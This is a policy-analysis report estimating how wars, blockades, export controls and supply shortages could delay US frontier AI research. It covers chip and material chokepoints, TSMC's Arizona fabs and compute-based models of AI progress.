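# Catastrophic risk from geopolitical disruption to AI research in the United States

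## What American AI research depends on, and what would count as a catastrophic disruption

A handful of American companies build most of the world's leading AI models, using equipment, materials and people from many countries. Here, a geopolitical disruption means a political event at home or abroad, such as a war, blockade, export ban, sabotage campaign or new law, that cuts off something this work needs. Such an event would affect a large part of the world's AI development because so much of the hardware is in the United States. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *AI chips* that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

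Companies that train the most capable models of their time are called frontier labs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Universities train researchers and publish methods that the labs adopt, but they work with far fewer chips and depend more on grants than on product revenue. A cut in federal science funding could therefore empty a university department without delaying the labs' next models, while a halt in chip deliveries would disrupt the labs' plans first.

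### The inputs

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it through repeated arithmetic, and running it takes more arithmetic, so labs need very fast processors to supply this processing power, called compute. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $34,000 when it was released in 2022, and a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge chips, mostly in Taiwan. Since chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents. Actual performance can differ from what these peak rates suggest.

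AI chips need a building with enough power to run them. One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, and the servers, cooling and other equipment around it roughly double that. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Individual sites are growing too. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Large sites make it easier to train large models, but they also put more of a lab's compute in one place.

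American AI research also depends on the people who decide what to compute. Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages in 2025, which suggests how scarce they are. Many researchers in the field come from abroad, so visa rules affect the supply. Good ideas can partly make up for missing hardware. The Chinese lab DeepSeek, for example, has devised methods that save a lot of it. But as Epoch AI points out, testing whether a new method works at scale often takes a great deal of compute.

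Compute is also the largest expense at the leading AI companies that publish a breakdown, with chips and computing time making up 54% to 62% of their total spending. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. In June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capital spending of those five owners was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months. A company that invests more than its business brings in has to borrow or draw down its reserves, so a financial crisis could slow the build-out even if no factories were damaged.

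Finally, the labs need governments to allow their work. A government can restrict who trains a model, who uses it and which foreigners work on it, and it can stop a new data centre from connecting to the grid. Several governments already impose requirements on any model trained with more than a set amount of compute.

### What the compute is for

Labs divide their compute between serving users, which the industry calls inference, and research and development. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. The research half includes the final training run for each released model and much other work, such as testing ideas in trial runs of increasing scale, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released.

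*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of that spending that went to final runs at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million, or 9.6%, went to final runs. At two much smaller Chinese companies, the shares estimated from stock-market filings were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation performed than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

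If OpenAI's 2024 ratio still held in 2025, final training runs took around 5% of the company's compute over the year, equivalent to using a fifth of its chips for three months. A lab that lost half its chips could therefore still train its next model, but it would have to run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers. It needs both, because it uses the experiments to decide what the next model should be, and the customers help pay for the chips.

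It also means that stopping a product's release is a different thing from slowing research. A lab that may not sell a finished model can usually go on using it in-house and start on the successor. The harm to research comes later, through lost revenue, if it comes at all. In the other direction, research can slow for months before customers notice, because the models on sale come from earlier work. (Denain and Wu assumed a gap of one quarter between the spending and the release.)

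### Installed compute and new supply

Installed compute is the chips already running in data centres, and new supply is the chips that arrive each year. An embargo or a blockade stops only new supply, while a missile strike or a long power cut disables only installed compute.

Each year's new supply of AI compute is very large compared with the existing stock. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, by Epoch AI's count. Suppose the stock was on course to keep tripling every year, but all deliveries stopped on 1 January. Even if every existing chip kept running, the world would have 58% of the expected compute by July and 33% by the following January.

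That calculation is too pessimistic about the labs' short-run position, partly because chips already sold take time to install. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. If deliveries had stopped then, installing the remaining chips would still have expanded working capacity by between 25% and 67%. The five frontier labs also probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so they could have tried to outbid other users for more. But the share held by other users is shrinking. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the total, and hold about 80% within five years.

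Chips also stay useful for years. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long contracts, which keep them in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A lab that could get no new chips could still do a lot of research. With a million H100 equivalents, it could run dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. So a cut in new supply slows research without halting it, and the size of the slowdown depends on how closely progress follows compute.

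### Deliberate, incidental and self-inflicted

A disruption is deliberate when somebody sets out to slow American AI, for instance by sabotaging a data centre or embargoing a material because AI chips need it. Under the definitions in the US Department of Homeland Security's glossary of risk terms (DHS, 2010), such a disruption is a threat rather than a hazard because it has a target. The people behind it can also adapt. If a lab hardens its data centre, a saboteur may instead attack the substation that powers it.

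A disruption is incidental when the damage to AI is a side effect, and the main example is a war over Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that Beijing wants unification for reasons that long predate language models and hold regardless of any economic benefit. It adds that Chinese regulators are weighing a proposal to stop local companies from using overseas chipmakers, including TSMC, which would be an odd step for a government that hoped to capture TSMC's factories. The historical argument is stronger, because the proposal would make equal sense for a government that expected the factories not to survive a war. A state that goes to war for other reasons can also decide during it to cut off American labs' supply of chips, so one conflict may involve both incidental and deliberate disruption.

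Self-inflicted disruptions come from the American government's own rules, such as a moratorium on training, a visa ban, or an export control that provokes foreign retaliation. DHS has a narrower category of "self-imposed" risks, which covers the unintended results of strategies that a country adopts against an outside danger. A self-inflicted slowdown can also be intended, and it need not be a mistake, since a government might hold back research that it thinks is dangerous.

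### How severe, and catastrophic for whom

The simplest measure of a disruption's severity is how many months it delays a given capability. A delay of under three months counts here as minor, three to twelve months as serious, and more than a year as very severe. These bands are a convention adopted for this report and do not come from any agency or earlier study. Three months is within the range of ordinary business trouble; in May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave needed about that long to install delivered hardware and start earning revenue from it. The upper bands are based on the American lead over China, which the Council on Foreign Relations reports is generally believed to be months, not years. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a delay of three to twelve months could use up that lead, and a longer one very probably would.

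A disruption can delay research for more or less time than the disruption itself lasts. A six-month blockade might set the labs back two months if they had chips already on the way, or two years if a factory burned down. Nobody can observe the delay directly, because that would require seeing how research would have gone without the disruption.

"Catastrophic" can describe the setback itself, meaning a delay well into the top band, or a wider disaster that the setback helps to cause. Such a disaster could be a war that a government starts because it fears falling behind, or an accident with a powerful system from a less careful developer that took the lead when the American labs stalled. Either kind of catastrophe can happen without the other, since a two-year delay might do little harm outside the industry and a short outage at the wrong moment in a crisis might do a lot. The two senses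 need separate evidence. Shipping data and models of progress can show how large a setback would be, but not how governments act when they think they are losing a race or whether slower research is safer.

It is easy to mistakenly attribute deaths to a setback in AI research. A war over Taiwan would kill a great many people whatever happened to AI, and those deaths count as a consequence of the setback only if it helped to start or widen the war. DHS separates direct consequences from indirect ones, which follow from the direct ones and from later decisions. It acknowledges that the line is often unclear and asks analysts to define what they count and apply that definition consistently.

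### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security analysts commonly break a risk into parts and multiply them. The formula is the same on FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US disaster agency, and in the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026):

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors who might do harm, their intentions and their means. Vulnerability is the weakness that lets them succeed, and consequence is the resulting harm. For an attack, DHS treats threat as the probability that someone attempts it and vulnerability as the probability that the attempt succeeds, so multiplying by a separate probability of success would count the same uncertainty twice.

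In a hypothetical example from DHS, a facility has a 5% chance of being attacked. The guards fail to stop an attack 10% of the time, and the security equipment then fails 30% of the time, so the chance of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.30, or 0.15%. The chance of a damaging natural disaster is 20%. The chance of damage from either cause is therefore 1 − (0.80 × 0.9985), or 20.12%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the natural disaster. Similarly, one war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI could add more to the risk facing American AI research than a long list of sabotage plots.

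Different evidence bears on each part:

| Part of the risk | Question for AI research | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who or what might cut an input, and how likely is it? | Past incidents, strategic theory, war games, forecasts |
| Vulnerability | How much of the input would go missing, and for how long? | Supply-chain data, the record of attacks and export controls |
| Consequence: the setback | How many months of delay would follow? | Models of AI progress, the effects of export controls in practice |
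| Consequence: a wider disaster | Would the delay make war or an AI accident more likely, or less? | Strategic theory, arguments about AI safety |

A known weakness of the formula is that its terms depend on one another. The Federation of American Scientists calls it a heuristic for this reason, and DHS warns that where people make the choices, the probability of an event may depend on its consequences. For example, the more a chip cut-off would hurt American labs, the more it might appeal to a rival who wants to slow them. But the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the same dependence should give Washington a stronger case, at home and with Beijing, for keeping Taiwan stable. Because dependence could make an attack either more or less likely, measuring it cannot by itself show whether the risk of attack is rising. DHS also notes that past frequencies generally cannot give precise estimates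 for new or very rare events. No war has yet cut off the supply of AI chips, so any probability assigned to one is a matter of judgement.

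## What supply-chain data show about single sources

Companies in at least five countries help make an AI chip such as Nvidia's GB300, and at several steps one firm or one country does nearly all the work. Analysts call such a step a chokepoint if its users cannot quickly find an alternative. Market shares help locate these chokepoints.

### From refined minerals to a data centre

The body of the chip is silicon, which smelters make from quartz. China produces 87% of the world's silicon metal, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper that measures concentration throughout the AI supply chain. China also produces 79% of the world's tungsten and 99% of the primary gallium, both of which Akimitsu counts as chip inputs. Five firms make 90% of the wafers, the thin silicon discs that carry the circuits.

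Chip factories, known as fabs, need extreme ultraviolet light machines to print the finest circuits on wafers, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Akimitsu, citing a 2021 report, puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge processor manufacturing at 92%, while the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) puts it at about 90%. TSMC makes the chips that Nvidia designs.

The processor also needs very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, right beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply all of it. The last step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory dies (separate pieces of silicon) into one chip. TSMC does about 90% of this packaging as well.

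Other manufacturers then build the chips into servers. Foxconn has a plant for GB300 servers in Houston, and Wistron has an assembly line in Dallas (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs*). But Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, still relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The servers then go into a data centre, where the difficulty is getting enough power. No single supplier dominates the power supply, but a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from under two years in 2008.

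### Putting every step on one scale

Industries report their market shares in different units, which makes the steps hard to compare. Akimitsu puts them on a common scale with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which American antitrust agencies use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each participant's percentage share of a market. TSMC's 90% share of advanced packaging contributes 90², or 8,100 points. The other 10% would add only 100 points even if one firm held all of it, so how it is divided hardly affects the total.

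On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000, and US antitrust agencies treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. That number is about nine for the use of frontier models and 1.2 for packaging.

| Step | Leading supplier | Share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
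| Gallium production | China | 99% | 9,804 |
| Silicon metal production | China | 87% | 7,590 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| Cloud services | Three largest firms together | 63% | 1,410 |
| Frontier-model usage | Largest provider | 19% | about 1,150 |

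Akimitsu leaves out the squared shares of small participants that the sources group together, so most of these values are lower bounds. The data vary in quality. The US Geological Survey estimates gallium production by country every year, whereas the packaging and memory shares come from market-research firms.

Akimitsu concludes that concentration is modest among the companies that sell AI and severe among the suppliers of its physical inputs. The evidence for the physical inputs is much better. The figure for model usage covers only OpenRouter, a platform through which developers send requests to many companies' models. It excludes use of the labs' own apps, and about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026 went to Chinese models, so the figure is a poor guide to the position of the American frontier labs.

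The index also counts firms at some steps and countries at others. In Akimitsu's data, developers of frontier models score around 500 when counted by firm but more than 5,000 when counted by country, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. The country is usually the better unit for geopolitical disruption, since a war or an embargo can stop all of a country's exporters at once. Akimitsu gives no index for leading-edge fabrication, but Taiwan's 92% share alone would contribute 8,464 points.

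### Why losing an input is worse than paying more for it

A supplier with 99% of a market can raise its price a great deal, but that does little harm if the buyer needs only a little of the product. Akimitsu expresses this with a standard result from the economics of production:

∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

Here C is the cost of making one unit of a product, p is the price of an input, and θ is the input's share of that cost. If the input makes up 20% of the cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the cost of the product by about 0.2%.

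Suppose a chip costs $30,000 to make, including $30 for gallium. If the price of gallium rises tenfold, the chip costs another $270, or 0.9%. (The true share is even smaller; Akimitsu calls it negligible.) A cut-off is far more dangerous than a price rise, because a chipmaker that needs gallium and cannot buy any cannot make the chip.

In a partial shortage, a chipmaker that spends almost nothing on gallium can afford to outbid most other users, so AI chips should be among the last products affected. To stop their production, a supplier would have to cut exports very deeply and also prevent resale through third countries. China's restrictions on gallium, which began in 2023, sharply raised its price outside China.

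Electricity is a partial exception. It is the largest cost of running a model once the hardware is in place, so higher electricity prices make AI more expensive to use. But it is a small share of the total cost when hardware is included.

### Stocks, substitutes and motives

Concentration data do not cover stockpiles. Gallium would score 9,804 whether chipmakers held a week's supply or three years' worth. An embargo would stop production almost at once if they held a week's supply, but it might end before anyone ran out if they held enough for three years. A large stock would take up little room, since the 909 tonnes of primary gallium the world produced in 2025 would fill fewer than three 40-foot shipping containers by volume. But companies often keep very little in reserve. During the chip shortage that followed the pandemic, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said American companies held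 five days' worth of chips.

The scores also don't measure how fast users could find another source. Gallium and ASML's machines both score close to 10,000, but gallium would be much easier to replace because it is a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium, so they could add recovery equipment without opening a mine. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current production. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan used to produce gallium but stopped when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Tungsten and processed rare earths look harder to replace, because the known substitutes perform much worse and new refineries take years to build.

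No other company makes machines like ASML's, but a fab keeps its machines after it has used up its materials. If ASML stopped deliveries, new leading-edge fabs could not open, but existing ones could keep running as long as they had spare parts and engineers to service the equipment. Similarly, a lab that stopped receiving chips would still have its installed compute.

Finally, a supplier's market share does not show whether it intends to restrict supply. The Stimson Center thinks the Netherlands is unlikely to stop Taiwan from getting lithography machines, whereas China has already restricted gallium exports. Taiwan wants to keep selling chips, but China might prevent it from doing so. Only forecasters try to estimate how likely that is.

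### TSMC's factories in Arizona

Making the chips elsewhere is the most direct way to reduce dependence on Taiwan, and TSMC plans to spend $265 billion on factories in Phoenix, Arizona. It broke ground on its fifth fab there on 4 December 2026, but only the first is making chips, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Apple says that fab is producing more than 100 million chips for its devices in 2026. The fab produces about as many usable chips per wafer as TSMC's plants in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*.

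The industry labels each generation of its technology in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer one. TSMC's dates for the Arizona plants have moved in both directions:

| Plant | Earlier target | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fab (4 nm) | First half of 2025 | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab (3 nm) | 2026, then 2028 | Volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
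| Third fab (2 nm and newer) | End of the decade | Still due by the end of the decade |
| Fifth fab | None | Construction begun, no production date |
| First TSMC packaging plant | None | Early construction, no production date |

The earlier dates for the first and third fabs come from the terms of TSMC's $6.6 billion federal grant, which are on the website of NIST, the US standards agency. The first fab was only a few months ahead of its target, which was set around the time production started.

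The second fab is a better test. TSMC originally planned to open it by 2026, then said it would take another year or two (TechPowerUp, *TSMC Delays Launch of Arizona Phase 2 Facility*). The grant terms set a date of 2028. In January 2026, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, moved the date forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production*, 2026). If TSMC meets that date, it will be ahead of the grant's schedule but about a year behind its original plan.

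TSMC's second Arizona fab has little slack in its schedule. EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* cites a report that TSMC would start installing equipment between July and September 2026, and that preparing the production lines can then take up to a year. Making an advanced chip involves more than 1,000 steps, and engineers have to get each of them working in the new building. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July the installation date had moved to the last quarter of 2026. If preparation takes a full year from then, it would end in the last quarter of 2027.

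Packaging is a more serious gap. In *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, James reported in July 2026 that every die TSMC made in Arizona for Blackwell, Nvidia's current generation of AI chips, still went to Taiwan for packaging. Saleem reports the same of the first GB300s from the plant. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore have stopped production of these chips as well as those TSMC makes on the island.

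TSMC is trying to close the gap. It has begun early work on its own packaging plant in Arizona, and in June 2026 it signed a ten-year agreement with the packaging company Amkor to expand capacity there (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). TSMC has not said which of its packaging lines will handle which chips, or when.

Politicians have promised more than these schedules support. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term in early 2029. Taiwan has called moving 40% of its chip capacity to the United States "impossible", according to a Reuters report cited by the Stimson Center. TSMC expects to have about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips in Arizona, but only after it finishes all the fabs it has announced. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts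 that the investment will make much difference before competition with China reaches a decisive stage, partly because Arizona is short of workers and water.

### How long a replacement would take

TSMC's Arizona fabs also give a rough idea of how long replacing lost capacity would take. The first fab was announced in 2020 and took more than four years to reach volume production. TSMC completed the building for the second in 2025 and expects volume production about two years later. Both projects drew on TSMC's engineers and a working supply chain in Taiwan.

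Some forecasts from 2022 were far longer. The technology policy director of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, said that losing Taiwan's engineers as well as its factories would set the world back at least a decade. The newsletter writer who interviewed him expected chip production to fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years and estimated that rebuilding would cost trillions of dollars.

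The estimates differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what would survive. The Arizona timetable shows how fast TSMC can add a factory while the rest of the company keeps running. The 2022 forecasts assume that the factories are gone, the people who know how to run them are trapped or scattered, and Taiwanese suppliers have stopped shipping. The halt in supplies would also affect Samsung and Intel, which run their own advanced fabs but use Taiwanese inputs. If a blockade left Taiwan's fabs and staff unharmed, production could resume when it ended.

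The estimates also have different end points. The 15-year forecast covers chips of every kind, including those in cars and washing machines. AI labs need only part of the leading-edge supply, and they can pay more for it than most other buyers. In an emergency, TSMC could give Nvidia some of the Arizona capacity that now serves Apple, since it already makes Nvidia's designs there. That would produce more Nvidia dies but would not add packaging capacity.

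The forecasts also predate the Arizona fab's first chips. A company rebuilding in the United States today would start with one working factory, a second nearly ready for its equipment, and more than 3,500 employees, so 15 years looks too long for restoring AI chip production. Two years is probably too short if a war destroyed the Taiwanese plants, because the Arizona projects drew on Taiwanese staff and suppliers throughout. Three to ten years seems more plausible for replacing the lost volume, though no comparable loss has happened before.

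### Fuel, helium and the 2026 Gulf crisis

Taiwan's fabs also need constant power, and the island depends heavily on fuel shipped by sea. In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, the former chief executive of Intel, warned that a complete cut in Taiwan's energy supply could hurt the world economy more than the Great Depression. He said a fab usually needs at least 90 days to return to normal after it stops (何, 2026, *前英特爾執行長示警台灣能源風險*). If that is right, a blackout of a few days could reduce a year's production by about a quarter, even if it damaged nothing.

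The war in Iran had already interrupted some chipmaking supplies. Iranian officials threatened ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. GovCIO Media & Research's *Geopolitical Tensions Highlight Need for Resilient AI Supply Chains* reports that an analyst at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, expected disruption to shipping and energy to affect chip manufacturing. Apart from the strikes on data centres in the Gulf, the clearest effect on the AI industry was a shortage of helium, which chip factories use to keep their production environment inert.

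Qatar produces 34% of the world's helium, and the war forced it to halt production. The Stimson Center notes that by late March, executives were telling Reuters the shortage had started to affect technology supply chains. On Akimitsu's scale, a 34% share contributes only 1,156 points, about a seventh of what TSMC's share of packaging contributes. Losing a supplier that is far from a monopoly can therefore disrupt supply chains if users have little in storage and other producers cannot expand quickly. Qatar had joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership that aims to secure the AI supply chain, but good relations did not prevent the shortage.

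Chipmaking continued during the shortage. In July TSMC was still sending dies from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, which suggests that Taiwan's packaging lines were working. When the conflict spread to the Red Sea that month, Taiwan's government brought forward its planning for winter oil and gas, but domestic energy supply remained stable and consumers noticed little, according to Chuang (2026) in *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*.

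Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs made a similar argument in its reply to Gelsinger on 19 July, according to CNA's *駁季辛格示警 經濟部：台灣能源及供應鏈韌性高* (2026). The ministry said the chip industry had kept operating through strong earthquakes, pandemic shipping disruption and several international energy crises. It added that Taiwan's semiconductor supply chain had never been completely interrupted, and that its companies had sped up deliveries during past global shortages.

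That record is good evidence that Taiwan can cope with damage to a few factories or the loss of one fuel supplier. It is weaker evidence about a blockade, because ships could still reach the island in all of those cases. In a blockade, Taiwan would have to run its fabs on stored fuel and materials, and might not be able to export the chips.

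## What models say about how far lost inputs would slow progress

A blockade that kept chips from leaving Taiwan would leave American labs with little more than the compute they already had. Estimating the delay in months requires a model of how compute produces better AI. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) provide an explicit one in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They built it for a milder case, in which OpenAI's compute keeps growing but more slowly after about 2028, but the same equations can give a first estimate for a blockade.

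### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by time horizon. METR, a research group that tests AI models, records how long software tasks take skilled people, and then finds the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled about every seven months. The model explains the growth with two equations. The first is:

Y = F(A × C)

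Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used to train the model, and A measures the quality of the algorithms. If a lab finds a method that gets the same result from half the compute, A doubles. The product of A and C is called effective compute, and F is the function that converts it into a time horizon.

The other equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that labs use for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much it helps to run more experiments, and β sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find. The equation has no term for researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that labs have enough people to think of ideas and that progress is limited by the compute for testing them.

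If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic progress eventually settles at λ/β times that rate. Suppose that training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g. Then:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here ε is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute with the algorithms unchanged. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, doubling training compute alone lengthens the time horizon by 37%, and doubling all research compute lengthens it by 85% once the algorithms have fully improved in response. Because g is multiplied by a constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

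Whitfill and colleagues infer that constancy from OpenAI's record, in which research compute and time horizon both rose exponentially. This is weak evidence that compute caused the rise in time horizon, because any two series that rise exponentially will fit a proportional rule, even if neither affects the other. OpenAI's staff also grew about 1.6-fold a year. When Whitfill and colleagues added staff to the model, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That version suits an embargo better, since an embargo would not remove the researchers.

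### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested the theory on two families of AI models with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained several sizes in nearly the same way, so the models within a family differ mainly in compute. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope.

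A single slope fits all 30 data points closely, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean that every point fell exactly on its line. The lines flatten a little at the top, possibly because Meta trained its largest Llama on the same text as the smaller ones, which is an inefficient use of compute. After Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, R² rose to 0.949. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and measured Llama's directly but less carefully than METR usually does.

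The test supports only the first equation. It shows the effect of more training compute, across about four orders of magnitude, when the algorithms stay the same. It cannot show whether algorithmic progress would slow if experimental compute stopped growing, which is the disputed question.

Using OpenAI's projection of its spending to 2030, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that AI agents would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implied. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because labs reach them after the slowdown has begun. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer, with one-week tasks delayed by seven years instead of two.

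Those dates already look too late. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, uses a time horizon of 87 hours, about half a working month, in the first half of 2026. If that is roughly right, labs will reach one-month tasks before the projected slowdown starts, and the slowdown will delay later milestones instead.

### A worked cut-off

Suppose American labs have 100 units of installed compute and expect to add 150 over the next year. That would be 2.5-fold growth, a little slower than the growth in the world's compute in 2025. If an embargo then removes 90% of the new supply, about the share of leading-edge chips that Taiwan makes, the labs add 15 units and finish with 115 instead of 250.

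Growth rates in the model are logarithmic, so the comparison is between ln 1.15 and ln 2.5:

0.140 / 0.916 ≈ 0.15

Under the proportional rule, the labs make 15% of the year's planned progress, or a little under two months' worth, and end the year roughly 10 months behind schedule. If half of progress does not depend on compute growth, they end it about 5 months behind.

What happens in the second year matters as much. In the table, planned deliveries also grow 2.5-fold, so the labs expect another 375 units.

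| Deliveries | Compute after one year | Compute after two years | Months behind after one year | Months behind after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 250 | 625 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% lost in year one, then 375 units | 115 | 490 | 10 | 3 |
| 90% lost in year one, then 150 units | 115 | 265 | 10 | 11 |
| 90% lost in both years | 115 | 153 | 10 | 18 |

If the factories survive and their expansion stays on schedule, the labs recover most of the lost ground within a year, because the second year's deliveries are much larger than the ones they missed. If the factories restart at their old capacity, the labs recover none of it. If a war destroys the factories, replacing them takes years and the delay reaches the very severe band.

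The first-year figure of 10 months omits two factors that would reduce the loss. The first is chips already sold but not yet installed. At the end of 2025, there were enough of these to increase working capacity by 25% to 67%. If they still arrived and only later deliveries fell by 90%, the loss under the proportional rule would be 5 to 8 months.

Labs could also shift compute from serving customers to research. The model depends on research compute, which was about half of OpenAI's total in 2025. A lab that raised the share to three quarters would have 86 units for research at the end of the year, compared with 50 at the start and 125 planned. It would lose about 5 months instead of 10. But it would have only 29 units left to serve users, down from 50, and it could make the switch only once.

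### Why a sudden shock does not follow the rule

The proportional rule describes progress after it has settled at its long-run rate. In the second equation, algorithmic progress depends on the amount of experimental compute, not its growth rate. The labs can run as many experiments the day after an embargo begins as they could the day before. Progress slows only gradually, as ideas become harder to find and the number of experiments barely rises.

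Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment has a half-life of months, slightly longer when compute growth slows. This lag hardly changes a forecast for 2033, but it matters a great deal in the first year of an embargo. Solving the second equation for the worked example, keeping λ/β at 0.95 and varying λ from 0.5 to 1, gives algorithmic progress at 75% to 85% of its normal pace over the first year, compared with 15% under the proportional rule. The total loss falls from 10 months to 6 or 7. If the embargo lasts two years, the labs end up 12 to 14 months behind instead of 18.

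The rule also assumes that labs divide research compute between experiments and final training runs in a fixed proportion, but they could change that proportion in an emergency. Final runs took roughly a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, so a lab with a similar split could double the size of its next run by cutting its other research by about a ninth. That would protect the next model but set back later ones somewhat.

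Other errors are in the opposite direction. A war that stopped chip deliveries would probably also raise energy prices, frighten investors and put some data centres at risk, but the equations include none of these effects. OpenAI's compute also grew in every year of the data, which cover 2018 to 2025, so applying the model to an embargo means extending it well beyond the conditions that Whitfill and colleagues fitted it to.

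### The case that algorithms matter more

Some of the people closest to the work credit compute with less of the progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He adds that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

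His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The total includes the later stages of training as well as the first, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply there that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

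An embargo on new chips could not stop a lab from training a model with 10^26 operations, because the chips already installed are more than enough. If each H100 sustained 400 trillion operations a second, 100,000 of them would finish the run in about a month. That number is under 1% of the world's working stock at the end of 2025.

Outside estimates also attribute a large share of AI progress to algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a lab can match last year's model with a sixth of the compute. Combined with 2.5-fold annual growth in compute, that would make algorithms responsible for two thirds of the growth in effective compute. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share at perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress.

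Whitfill and colleagues estimate a lower figure from their own data, about 3.5-fold a year, but their 95% confidence interval is 2-fold to 37-fold. Nobody has measured algorithmic progress precisely enough to rule out either Kaplan's view or a roughly even split.

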